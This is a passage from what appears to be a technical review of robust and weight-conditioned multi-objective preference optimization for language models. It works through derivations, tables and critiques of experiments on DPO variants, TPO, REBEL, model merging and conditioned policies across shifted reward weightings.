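Group robust preference optimization is a more direct option if the training data come from several known groups. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method computes a separate DPO loss for each group's preferences and trains against the worst weighting of those losses. If each group judged by its own weighting of the attributes, this would guard against any change in the groups' proportions. But the designer needs to know who belongs to which group, and a single dataset labelled at a single weighting has no such groups.

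Jian and Yang combined this idea with two others in tri-level preference optimization (TPO). TPO lets an imagined adversary change the group proportions, disturb the prompt embeddings, and flip some labels. Each change has its own radius, so a designer can switch any of them off.

Flipping labels is the part that resembles a new weighting. Suppose the adversary may flip the label on a pair with probability up to $\rho$, and let $m$ be the DPO margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The worst-case loss is then

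$$\log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big) + \rho\,\max(m, 0)$$

In ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss because the left-hand term keeps falling. With the extra term, the loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ for any $\rho$ between 0 and one half. At that margin, the model gives the preferred response a probability of $1 - \rho$ of winning, so with $\rho = 0.1$ the target is 90% confidence on each pair. When $\rho$ reaches one half, the best margin is zero, and the model gives both responses an equal probability of winning.

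A real change of weights flips labels only on pairs where the attributes conflict. TPO cannot identify those pairs, so it lowers the target confidence on every pair. For two uncorrelated attributes, moving from weights of (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) flips about 43% of labels. Allowing for that many flips would require a $\rho$ of 0.43, which would limit the model to 57% confidence even on pairs that every weighting ranks the same way. Jian and Yang considered values of $\rho$ only up to 0.2.

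### Why a sweep over weightings gives a straight line

Both Xu and colleagues and Sahu and Wells present their emotion results as curves, with the weight on anger along the bottom and the average mixture reward up the side. When the mixture is a weighted sum, the shape of these curves is fixed in advance, because a fixed policy gives the same responses at every weighting and the weights come outside the average:

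$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_w(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big] = \sum_{k} w_k\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

For a policy with average scores $A$ on anger and $F$ on fear, the result at weight $\alpha$ on anger is $F + \alpha(A - F)$, a straight line from $F$ to $A$. Apart from sampling noise, these two scores determine the result at every weighting, so testing at eleven weightings adds no information beyond them. With $K$ attributes, the $K$ average scores determine the results.

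The next table gives three invented policies.

| Policy | Anger | Fear | Reward at 0.1 | Reward at 0.5 | Reward at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Better on both | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The specialist's reward drops sharply as anger gains weight, but at its training weight of 0.1 it performs better than the balanced policy. The balanced policy's nearly flat line is not enough to show robustness, because a policy that scored 0.2 on both emotions would have an even flatter line and a lower reward at every weighting.

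Sahu and Wells observe that the reward of ordinary DPO falls linearly as the test weight moves away from the training weight of 0.1, and take this as a sign of overoptimization. But the reward is linear in the test weight by arithmetic, and it falls as the weight increases for any policy that scores higher on fear than on anger. Such a policy's reward also rises slightly when the weight moves from 0.1 to 0, so it doesn't peak at the training weight.

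Each policy's score is a straight line in the weight. The lines for the specialist and the balanced policy cross only at a weight of one third, so which of them is better depends on the weighting. The third policy scores higher than the specialist at both ends and therefore at every weighting in between, so it would be a better choice even if the weighting never changed from the one used in training.

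This result doesn't hold for geometric mixing. One policy's responses might score 0.9 and 0.1 on the two emotions half the time and 0.1 and 0.9 the other half, while another policy's responses all score 0.5 and 0.5. With a weighted sum, both policies average 0.5 at every weighting. With an equally weighted geometric mean, the first averages 0.3 and the second still averages 0.5. A geometric sweep can therefore show whether two qualities occur in the same response. But its curve still can't bulge upwards, because each response's score is a convex function of the weight (its graph is straight or sags), and an average of convex functions is convex.

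Preference accuracy at the two corners doesn't determine accuracy at the weightings between them either. Accuracy counts pairs instead of averaging rewards, and the pairs on which the objectives conflict change labels at different weightings.

### The emotion tests

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first four tokens of short texts from an emotion dataset and had it write up to 64 more. They trained the policies for 40 passes through preference pairs labelled with a weight of 0.1 on anger, then tested them at weights across the range. Both robust versions of DPO kept a stable reward throughout and beat ordinary DPO once the test weight had moved towards anger.

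A level line means that the policy's average anger and fear scores are about equal, although the training labels gave fear nine times the weight. The robust policies may have learned to write texts with both emotions, or they may have learned less about fear. Their geometric curves were stable too. If a policy had alternated between angry and fearful texts, its curve would have sagged in the middle, so the two emotions seem to have occurred at similar levels within each text. Those levels could be high or low. The comparison with DPO only partly settles which, because any policy that hasn't specialized in fear can easily beat DPO's low reward at the anger end.

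Sahu and Wells ran the same sweep with a different underlying method. REBEL, short for regression to relative reward, has the current policy write two responses to each prompt, scores both, and fits the policy to the size of the gap:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

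Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round, and $\eta$ sets how much one round can change it. DPO's labels record only which response won. REBEL also uses how much better that response was, so a pair whose rewards differ by 0.01 hardly changes the policy.

Sahu and Wells then made three robust versions of REBEL, using the gradient penalty, the exponential weights, and a third distance called chi-squared. The chi-squared version ignores every pair whose loss is below a cutoff and weights the others by how far their loss exceeds it. Plain REBEL lost reward as the weight on anger increased, much as DPO did, so using the size of the gap did not prevent specialization. All three robust versions lost less reward, and the chi-squared version was the most stable.

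Xu and colleagues report stable rewards across the whole range for two robust variants of DPO, Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO, but Sahu and Wells found that the same methods gave only modest improvements over DPO. Differences in training data may explain some of the gap. Xu and colleagues made repeated passes over a fixed dataset, while Sahu and Wells collected 64 new pairs in each of 40 rounds. Robustness to the quirks of a particular sample should matter less when the sample keeps changing.

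### Five ArmoRM scores

For a test closer to ordinary use, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on HelpSteer2 prompts. They labelled its responses using two equally weighted ArmoRM attributes, then measured five scores: helpfulness, correctness and coherence as defined in HelpSteer, honesty as defined in UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM's overall score. They describe three of the five as unseen in training, but the number depends on which two attributes were used for labelling.

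| Attributes in the training mixture | Measured scores that were in the mixture | Unseen scores |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback), complexity (HelpSteer) | None | 5 |
| Helpfulness (UltraFeedback), coherence (HelpSteer) | Coherence | 4 |
| Correctness, helpfulness (both HelpSteer) | Correctness, helpfulness | 3 |

Some of these are only partly unseen. The overall score comes from the same reward model as the training labels, and the second mixture already includes helpfulness from UltraFeedback, though the test uses HelpSteer's version.

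Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO beat ordinary DPO on all five scores after training on any of the three mixtures. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness to a shift in rewards, but the last mixture makes that hard to accept as the whole explanation. Its two attributes are both among the five scores, and the robust models beat DPO on both, so they also beat it on the average of the two, which is the mixture DPO was trained on. DPO therefore did worse even when the weights had not changed.

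Xu and colleagues found a similar result in another experiment in the same paper. They trained models at equal weights on honesty and complexity, then tested them at seven weightings, ranging from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other. The robust models clearly outperformed DPO as the weights moved in either direction. Because each model's score changes linearly with the weights, models that are ahead on both sides of the middle must also be ahead in the middle.

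Sahu and Wells repeated the five-score test on 128 prompts, with correctness and helpfulness as the training attributes. DPO and plain REBEL did noticeably worse on the three unseen scores, and the robust versions of REBEL brought larger improvements than the robust versions of DPO. The paper describes the two training attributes as equally weighted but also gives the mixing weight as 0.1, so the size of the shift is unclear.

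### Robustness or less overfitting

Overfitting means learning chance features of the training data, such as which of two similar responses was randomly labelled as better. An overfitted model does worse on all new data, including new data labelled at the training weighting. The gradient penalty, the exponential weights and TPO's cap on confidence could all reduce overfitting. A method that did nothing else would still look robust in any test that reports results only at the shifted weightings.

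If a method protects against new weights, its lead over DPO should be larger after the shift than before it, and it might even trail DPO before the shift. If the method merely overfits less, its lead should be similar before and after. Checking this requires results at both the training and test weightings, which Jian and Yang report. They trained at a weight of 0.2 on anger, tested at 0.8, and averaged preference accuracy over three runs.

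| Base model | DPO at 0.2 | DPO at 0.8 | TPO's lead at 0.2 | TPO's lead at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 86.9% | 82.9% | +0.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.6% | 74.0% | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.8% | 86.9% | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.2% | 82.7% | +5.3 | +4.6 |

The Qwen results fit the robustness explanation, since TPO has almost no advantage at the training weighting and a clear one after the shift. The Llama results don't fit it, because TPO's lead is slightly smaller after the shift. On those models, TPO is a better training method in general but gives no extra robustness to new weightings.

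Wasserstein DPO is even less consistent. At the shifted weighting, it scored 84.0% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, ahead of DPO's 82.9%, but 85.3% on Llama-3.2-1B, behind DPO's 86.9%. At the training weighting, it was behind DPO on both models, by 2.0 and 1.2 points. The Qwen results show the trade-off that a robust method should show, while on Llama the method lost accuracy at both weightings. Both differences at the shifted weighting are between two and three times their standard errors, which are themselves rough because each method had only three runs.

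Jian and Yang also tested each part of TPO alone. If TPO worked by preparing the model for a particular kind of change, the label-flipping part should help most when the weighting changes. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it reached 83.3% at the shifted weighting, only slightly above DPO. The part that perturbs prompt embeddings reached 85.0%, although the prompts in that test hadn't changed. These results fit a general regularizing effect better than protection against a particular shift, though the 85.0% figure varied by about a point between runs.

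The group part alone, a form of group robust preference optimization, scored 82.3% on Qwen and 86.9% on Llama, no better than DPO on either. It had little chance to do better, because Jian and Yang formed their six groups by clustering similar prompts and responses, and labelled every group at the same weighting. The method is designed for changes in the groups' proportions, and it can't learn about other weightings from groups that all share one. Groups with different weightings would be a fairer test.

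### Stopping DPO earlier

The simplest remedy for overfitting is to stop training sooner, and Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on how well this works. They trained models on ArmoRM's overall score and tested them on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They compared DPO at several stopping points but did not test a held-out weighting.

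On Llama-3.2-1B, DPO averaged 28.3% across the six benchmarks after two passes through the data, 27.5% after four and 27.2% after six. Wasserstein DPO averaged 28.3% or 29.2% depending on its radius, and KL DPO 28.8% or 29.3% depending on its temperature. Stopping DPO after two passes closes up to half of the gap between the four-pass model and the best robust model. Most of the remaining gap comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. On the other five benchmarks, two-pass DPO averaged 24.4% and the four robust models averaged between 24.0% and 24.6%.

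The damage is clearer in the larger model. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO's IFEval score fell from 62% after two passes to 53% after four, while KL DPO reached 72% to 75%. In mathematics, DPO scored 3% and KL DPO 22% to 24%. The 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored 8% in mathematics, so the 8-billion-parameter model has probably lost an ability it had before.

Jian and Yang trained the same 8B model with ordinary DPO for one pass, using different prompts and a $\beta$ ten times as large, which penalizes drift from the reference model more heavily. Their DPO model scored 19.5% in mathematics and 75.4% on IFEval, close to the KL DPO results of Xu and colleagues. The differences in data and settings prevent an exact comparison, but much of KL DPO's advantage on this model seems to come from a baseline that training had badly degraded. In Jian and Yang's comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, Wasserstein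 DPO averaged 28.0% and DPO 28.3%. Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy preference data, had the best average, just under 29%. It had come last on both small models in the emotion test at the shifted weighting.

The two tests with changed weights in Xu and colleagues' paper lack such a control. The five-score comparison trained every method for four passes, although DPO scored best on the leaderboard after two. The emotion test used 40 passes. Repeating both tests with DPO stopped at several points would show how much of the robust methods' advantage remains.

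The results of Sahu and Wells' emotion test are harder to explain by overfitting in this narrow sense, because each round used new pairs and no policy could memorize old ones. DPO and plain REBEL also did well at the training weighting and badly away from it, which looks more like specialization than a general failure. But a policy that learns to favor fear is fitting its labels, so it matters how much fear the robust policies lost in gaining anger.

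A fixed policy's scores at every weighting depend only on its average anger score and its average fear score, so the tester can plot each policy as a point with one average on each axis. DPO models stopped at different times, or trained with different values of $\beta$, trace out a path. Without further training, a system that randomly assigns each prompt to either the DPO model or the reference model can reach any point on the straight line between the two. A robust method adds something only if its point lies beyond what these simpler alternatives can reach. None of the three papers reports that comparison.

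### Tuning, test prompts and model size

Every robust method has at least one setting that controls how cautious it is. A tester who chooses that setting from results at the shifted weighting is using information about the shift that the test is meant to withhold. In the emotion test, this would mean choosing the balance between anger and fear that suits the test. Jian and Yang avoided the problem by choosing settings on separate validation data labelled at the training weight of 0.2, so although TPO has more settings to tune than any of its competitors, its advantage at 0.8 did not come from tuning at 0.8. They tuned the competing methods on the same data where they could and otherwise used published defaults.

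Xu and colleagues report results for several settings but don't describe a validation procedure for choosing among them. On the leaderboard, they used temperatures of 0.1 and 0.05 for the 1B model but 0.005 for the 3B model. Someone training a new model would have to guess which setting to use, and a poor guess can hurt performance. In Jian and Yang's experiments, moderate values of the label-flipping radius improved robustness, but overly large values reduced accuracy.

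The number of test prompts limits what the curves can show. Sahu and Wells measured the emotion rewards on 64 prompts. If single scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.35, a plausible assumption, the average over 64 responses has a standard error of about 0.04. The standard error of the difference between two policies is then about 0.06, so small gaps between curves could easily be noise. Testing at more weightings doesn't help, because every point on a line depends on the same two averages, so a lead at nine of eleven weightings doesn't count as nine independent pieces of evidence.

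Sahu and Wells' test on the HH-RLHF data is larger, with up to 1,024 pairs. They trained on ArmoRM's overall score and then measured preference accuracy against the crowdworkers' choices, so the prompts and the source of the labels changed along with the balance of qualities.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KL DPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
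| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Each figure has a reported uncertainty of one to two points, so Wasserstein DPO's lead over DPO could be chance on either model. Plain REBEL, which has no added robustness, did slightly better than Wasserstein DPO, so switching from DPO to REBEL helped about as much as making DPO robust. The chi-squared version of REBEL beat plain REBEL by 3.5 points on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger, which is better evidence that adding robustness helps, at least for REBEL.

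The 8B models appear only in this test and on the leaderboard. The largest models that any of the three teams tested at a changed weighting have 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable current systems. Jian and Yang's results give no sign that larger policies are more robust to new weights, although Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust to different mixtures of training data. When the weight on anger rose from 0.2 to 0.8, DPO lost 3.9 points on the smaller Qwen model and 4.6 on the larger, and 1.8 on the smaller Llama model and 2.5 on the larger. Both 3B models were also less accurate than their smaller relatives at the training weighting, which suggests that the DPO settings were a poor fit for them. Jian and Yang note that, within each model family, TPO gained more where DPO had started lower, so TPO's large leads on the 3B models may be partly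 due to weak baselines.

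## Models that are told the new weighting

A conditioned policy receives the weights along with the prompt, but it may ignore them or respond sensibly only to weightings used in training. The usual test uses weightings that lie between the trained ones. This test is easier than it sounds, because the best policies for those weightings follow directly from the best policies for each objective alone.

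Conditioning is older than language models. Lee and colleagues trace it to multi-objective reinforcement learning, where by 2011 researchers were feeding the weights into the function that estimates future reward, so that one training run could cover every trade-off. C-MORL, a 2025 method from the same field, instead trains a population of separate policies, on the grounds that conditioning scales poorly as the number of states and objectives grows.

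### Ways to supply the weights

The simplest way to tell a model the weighting is to write it in the prompt. At each training step, a program draws a weighting, puts it in front of the user's request, and rewards the response by its mixture reward under that weighting. The network needs no new parts. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) combined this with DPO in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. The model writes two responses, and the one with the higher mixture reward becomes the preferred response. Rewards-in-Context, another prompt-based method, puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights, so someone has to work out which combinations of scores the model can reach.

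Weights can also enter through added parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, pass them through a small network $g$ and add the result to the language model's final hidden state, the internal vector from which the output layer calculates a score for every possible next token:

$$h = h_{\text{base}} + g(w)$$

Because the output layer is linear, a given change in the weighting shifts a token's score by the same amount at every position and for every prompt. More weight on harmlessness could raise the score of "sorry", but it would do so equally for safe and dangerous requests. Panacea, which Lee and colleagues used as a comparison, puts the objective weights inside each layer of a small add-on network, where their effect can vary with the context.

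Model merging starts with one model per attribute and averages their parameters in proportion to the requested weights. In Rewarded Soups, a request for 80% helpfulness sets each parameter to 0.8 times the helpful model's value plus 0.2 times the harmless model's. Bone Soups instead trains its models at mixed weightings, such as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), then calculates which average of them suits the request.

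Decoding-time mixing keeps the single-attribute models separate and combines their probabilities for each next token. It needs no further training, but it has to run every model for every token.

### The best policies form one family

Applied to attribute $k$ alone, the exact solution for training with a KL penalty gives the corner policy

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_k(x)}$$

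where $Z_k$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Now raise each corner policy to the power of its attribute's weight and multiply the results. Because the weights sum to one, the reference probability comes out with a power of one, and the exponents add up to the mixture reward:

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)/\beta}}{\prod_k Z_k(x)^{w_k}} \;\propto\; \pi^*_w(y \mid x)$$

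The best policy for a weighting is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the corner policies, rescaled to sum to one. This holds only if the mixture reward is a weighted sum and every corner policy uses the same reference model and $\beta$.

Suppose the reference model gives the three responses from the earlier example, A, B and C, equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.2.

| Response | Helpfulness corner | Harmlessness corner | Geometric mean, equal weights | Plain average of the corners |
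|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Calculating the equal-weights policy directly from the mixture rewards of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.55 gives the same 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. B is the second most likely response at each corner but the most likely at equal weights, because neither corner policy gives it a very low probability. Choosing at random between the two corner policies, which is equivalent to taking their plain average, would give B 22% of the time.

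Decoding-time mixing applies this formula one token at a time, which can give different results from applying it to whole responses. Suppose both corner models begin a response with either of two words, each half the time. After the first word, both models assign the same probabilities to what follows. After the second, there are two possible endings, and one model produces the first ending 90% of the time while the other produces the second ending 90% of the time. Mixing token by token with equal weights starts with the second word half the time. The exact formula does so only 37.5% of the time, because each ending that follows the second word is unlikely under one of the models.

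Merging adds another approximation because a network's output scores generally aren't linear in its parameters. If they were, averaging two models' parameters would match token-by-token mixing.

### What a nearby weighting can cost

Suppose a model is optimal at weighting $w$, and a user asks for $w'$. Write $V_w(\pi)$ for a policy's average mixture reward minus its KL penalty, and $J_k(\pi)$ for its average score on attribute $k$. Let $\pi$ be the best policy at $w$ and $\pi'$ the best at $w'$. The user's loss from getting $\pi$ instead of $\pi'$ is

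$$V_{w'}(\pi') - V_{w'}(\pi) = \big[V_w(\pi') - V_w(\pi)\big] + \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\big[J_k(\pi') - J_k(\pi)\big]$$

The KL penalties are the same under both weightings, so they drop out of the sum on the right. The first bracket can't be positive, because $\pi$ is the best policy at $w$. If average scores on any attribute can differ by at most $R$, then

$$V_{w'}(\pi') - V_{w'}(\pi) \;\le\; R \sum_k |w'_k - w_k|$$

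The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. If the weight on helpfulness drops from 0.80 to 0.75 and the weight on harmlessness rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the L1 distance is 0.10, and the loss is at most a tenth of the reward range.

The actual loss is usually much smaller than the bound. In the example, scores on both attributes range from 0.2 to 0.9, so the bound for this move is 0.07, but the loss from using the 0.80 policy at 0.75 is only 0.0014. For small moves, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of the distance. When the harmlessness corner's policy is used for a user who cares only about helpfulness, the loss is 0.49.

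If a network is within some gap $\varepsilon$ of the best policy at a trained weighting, its loss at a nearby one is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the bound above, even if it just rounds the request to the trained weighting. Experiments still need to measure $\varepsilon$ and test whether the network improves on rounding when the trained weightings are far apart. The derivation doesn't guarantee that one network can represent the whole family of policies. Similarly, Lee and colleagues prove that a conditioned policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best at every weighting is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst case, but they assume that such a policy exists.

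A network that ignores the weights is a useful lower baseline. Lee and colleagues show that the best such policy is the one for the average training weighting, which is usually equal weights. In the example, when the user puts 0.8 on helpfulness, that policy earns an average mixture reward of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for the policy made for the user's weighting.

### Between the trained weightings and beyond them

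He, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most explicit test of unseen weightings in *One Model for All*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the weights in the prompt, and they count any valid weighting missing from the training set as unseen. The training set included both corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the nine weightings between them in steps of 0.1. Every valid weighting of two attributes is a weighted average of the two corners, so it lies inside the convex hull of the trained weightings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. He and colleagues therefore say that their test measures interpolation and that extrapolation is impossible in their setup.

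That is correct, but it follows from the training set they chose. If a tester trains only on weights from 0.4 to 0.6 and then asks for a corner, the test measures extrapolation. The geometric-mean formula still works there, but with a negative power. To reach the helpfulness corner from the policies at 0.6 and 0.4, the tester has to cube the first and divide by the square of the second. If each policy's log-probabilities are off by up to 0.1, the errors can add up to 0.5 before rescaling. Between the two trained weightings, the powers are positive and sum to one, so the combined error can't exceed 0.1. A network that has learned the family slightly wrong will therefore do much worse outside the trained range than inside it.

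A weighting can also be inside the hull but far from every trained weighting. He and colleagues drew their test weights as whole percentages, and each was within 0.05 of a trained weight, so the L1 distance to the nearest trained weighting was at most 0.10. They write that the model copes with preferences that "significantly differ" from those in training. But a model that treated 37% as 40% would probably pass, so the results can't show that the network learned a smooth range of policies instead of eleven separate ones.

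Interpolation is a more serious test with more attributes, because training soon has to leave gaps. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 weightings for two attributes, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. If a model is trained only on the three corners of the triangle of three-attribute weightings, the equal weighting is inside the convex hull of the trained points but at an L1 distance of 1.33 from each of them.

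### What the measures leave out

Researchers usually plot a conditioned policy's average scores at several weightings, with one attribute on each axis. The outermost points form a Pareto front, the set of trade-offs from which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Hypervolume reduces the plot to one number. For two attributes, it is the area covered by the rectangles between a chosen reference point and each plotted point, with overlaps counted once.

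Take a system that gives A, B and C at three different weightings, and a second system that never gives B.

| Reference point | A, B and C | A and C only | Advantage from adding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.52 | 0.32 | 63% |
| (−1, −1) | 3.32 | 3.12 | 6% |

The absolute advantage is 0.20 in both rows, but the percentage depends heavily on the reference point. Hypervolume also doesn't measure which weighting produced which point. A system that gave the harmless response C to users who wanted helpfulness, and the helpful response A to users who wanted harmlessness, would still score the full 0.52. Extra weightings can never reduce the area, because poor responses inside the covered region leave it unchanged.

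He and colleagues use Kendall's tau to check whether the model delivers the trade-off that the user requested. They compare every pair of requests to see whether the model's scores shift in the right direction between them. Tau is 1 if all pairs are in the right order, 0 if half are, and −1 if none are, so the reversed system above would get −1. Tau doesn't measure how far the scores move, so a model whose scores barely changed between 0% and 100% helpfulness could still get 1. It also doesn't measure quality, so bad responses in the right order count as much as good ones.

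Lee and colleagues also report the average mixture reward, scoring each response under the weighting the user asked for. At weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on helpfulness, the system that answers A, B, C averages 0.72 and the reversed one averages 0.44. Because an average can hide poor performance at one weighting, they report the lowest mixture reward across the range too.

### Results at unseen and trained weightings

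He and colleagues tested four groups of unseen weightings on each of two attribute pairs, humor with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. Their model had a tau of 1 in all eight cases, while Rewards-in-Context ranged from 0.6 to 1. The reported values are all multiples of 0.2, which fits five weightings per group. With five weightings, a random order would be perfect one time in 120, so the model does respond to the weights.

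The hypervolumes are harder to interpret. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the groups of unseen weightings scored between 13.3 and 15.6, higher than the 10.2 for the trained weightings. He and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets because the unseen weightings cover only part of the front, but that would make their hypervolume smaller. Their scores may be higher because they were measured from a more distant reference point. Measuring how much performance drops at unseen weightings would require the same reference point and equal numbers of trained and unseen requests, and they don't report that comparison.

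Their method also uses the weights in an unusual way, as targets for the model's scores. In addition to the mixture reward, it applies a penalty when the model's normalized average scores stray too far from the weights. A normalized score of 1 is the running average for that attribute, and 0 is two standard deviations below it. A mixture reward alone would ignore an attribute with zero weight. Because of the penalty, however, a user who gives harmlessness no weight may get a model trained to be less harmless than average, even on prompts where being harmless wouldn't lower its other scores.

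Removing this penalty lowered a Qwen2.5-7B model's tau from 0.96 to 0.56 and its hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3. With the penalty but no mixture reward, tau was 0.02. Control was weaker with three attributes. Across 11 weightings of harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, the average tau was 0.66, twice that of Rewards-in-Context but well below the near-perfect results for pairs.

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of supplying the weights, using the same base model, Llama 2 7B. The next table shows their results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails prompts, measured at 11 weightings and averaged over five runs. MAESTRO is their own method.

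| Method | Where the weights enter | Hypervolume | Average mixture reward | Lowest mixture reward | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Merged parameters | 8.8 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | Merged parameters | 9.5 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 18.8 or more |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in prompt | 6.6 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | Added parameters | 7.7 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
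| MAESTRO | Weights in prompt | 10.6 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Lee and colleagues didn't hold out any weightings on purpose, but the table includes a test of unseen ones. Rewarded Soups trains only at the corners, so it wasn't trained on any of the nine weightings between them, all of which are far from the trained ones. MAESTRO, which trained across the whole range, earned about a third more reward on average. Some of this gap probably comes from averaging parameters instead of probabilities, since the geometric mean of ideal corner policies would be exact for the weightings between them. The methods also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate how much reward is lost because a weighting is unseen.

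The advantage depends on the task. For summaries, where the two attributes barely conflict, MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume (1.48, against 1.47 for Bone Soups) but came third on average mixture reward, behind Panacea and Bone Soups.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern with Google's PaLM 2 models. Merging two specialists trained with online DPO gave the widest range of trade-offs and the highest score on each single attribute. Their prompt-conditioned model balanced the two attributes better between those extremes, which they attribute to each specialist doing poorly on the attribute it wasn't trained on. But their program rounded every training weight to one decimal place, and they tested at those same 11 values, so the test included no unseen weightings. They also checked the results with a different judge, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, whose judgments favored their model over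 each alternative by 3 to 15 percentage points at weightings of 80–20 and 20–80.

### Choosing which weightings to train on

Including a weighting in the training set doesn't ensure that the model learns it. Gupta and colleagues drew training weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of numbers that sum to one. With two attributes that share a single setting $\alpha$, draws cluster near the extremes, where one attribute gets all the weight, when $\alpha$ is below 1. They spread evenly when $\alpha$ is 1 and cluster around equal weights when it is above 1.

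On helpfulness and harmlessness, the best $\alpha$ was 1.0, and a low $\alpha$ produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries, the best $\alpha$ was 0.7, and a high $\alpha$ produced a model that gave nearly the same response whatever the weights. This may be because most pairs keep the same label across weightings near the middle, so training on them does little to make the model's responses depend on the weights.

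Lee and colleagues ran into the same problem. Of three fixed distributions of weightings, the one most concentrated around equal weights was best for the pair of harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humor and helpfulness, so they let the distribution change during training. In each round, their program draws eight weightings, has the model respond under each, and shifts the distribution towards the weightings that earned the lowest rewards. It then draws 64 weightings from the shifted distribution and trains the policy on them. When shifting the distribution, it replaces raw scores with a smoothed rank within the batch so that an attribute with a wide scale doesn't dominate.

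The adversary chooses among distributions of weightings rather than single weightings. If it could pick the single worst weighting, training would become unstable as that weighting changed and would neglect the rest of the range. On both attribute pairs, the adaptive distribution matched or beat all three fixed ones.

One weakness is that a low reward doesn't necessarily mean the policy handles a weighting badly. In the example with A, B and C, even the best response earns less at equal weights than at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, so the adversary could keep choosing equal weights even if the policy were perfect. Training on the gap between the achieved reward and the best achievable reward would avoid this, but finding the best achievable reward requires training a separate model for each weighting.

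The base model matters as well. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented Gupta and colleagues' method on Llama 2 7B, the responses hardly changed with the weights, even after four passes through the data and a search over settings. Their explanation is that the DPO labels depend on the weights only if the model already writes responses that differ along both attributes. Gupta and colleagues had also trained all the parameters of a larger model, whereas Lee and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters.

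### A separate model for each weighting

Some plots of results across weightings do not test a conditioned policy. Chen and colleagues report results at weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, but they trained a new model at each weight, so none of the weightings was held out.

Their method, RACO, changes how training combines conflicting objectives. Ordinary weighted training calculates each objective's gradient, the direction in which its loss changes fastest, and follows the weighted sum. When the gradients point in opposing directions, this can help one objective and hurt the other. RACO adds a correction towards a direction that also helps the objective that is improving least. The correction could overshoot in favor of the objective the user cares less about, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at its weight.

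Chen and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with brevity and human-judged quality as the objectives. The two conflicted on 60% of the pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods they tried on Llama-3.1-8B improved quality, but only RACO also made the model favor shorter summaries. The cap on the correction made the most difference at weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and little at equal weights.

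Separately trained models like these are the standard to compare a conditioned policy against. At any given weighting, the gap between the two is the performance lost by using one network for all weightings. He and colleagues trained separate models at five weightings, using standard reinforcement learning on the mixture reward. On humor and helpfulness, their conditioned model had more than twice the hypervolume of the separate models, 14.2 against 6.8. Conditioning alone shouldn't let a model beat well-trained specialists at their own weightings, so the separate models may have been poorly trained. The comparison also favors the conditioned model by counting 11 of its weightings against 5 for the separate models. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how closely the network approximates the best policies.

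The clearest argument for conditioning is that it saves compute. Lee and colleagues needed 102 GPU hours to train eleven separate models, or about nine hours each, and their one conditioned model took about as much compute as one of those.

### Objectives described in words

A new weighting only rebalances attributes that the model has already trained on. A new attribute is harder to handle, because the geometric-mean formula has no corner policy for it. The old corner policies help only to the extent that the new attribute resembles a combination of the old attributes.

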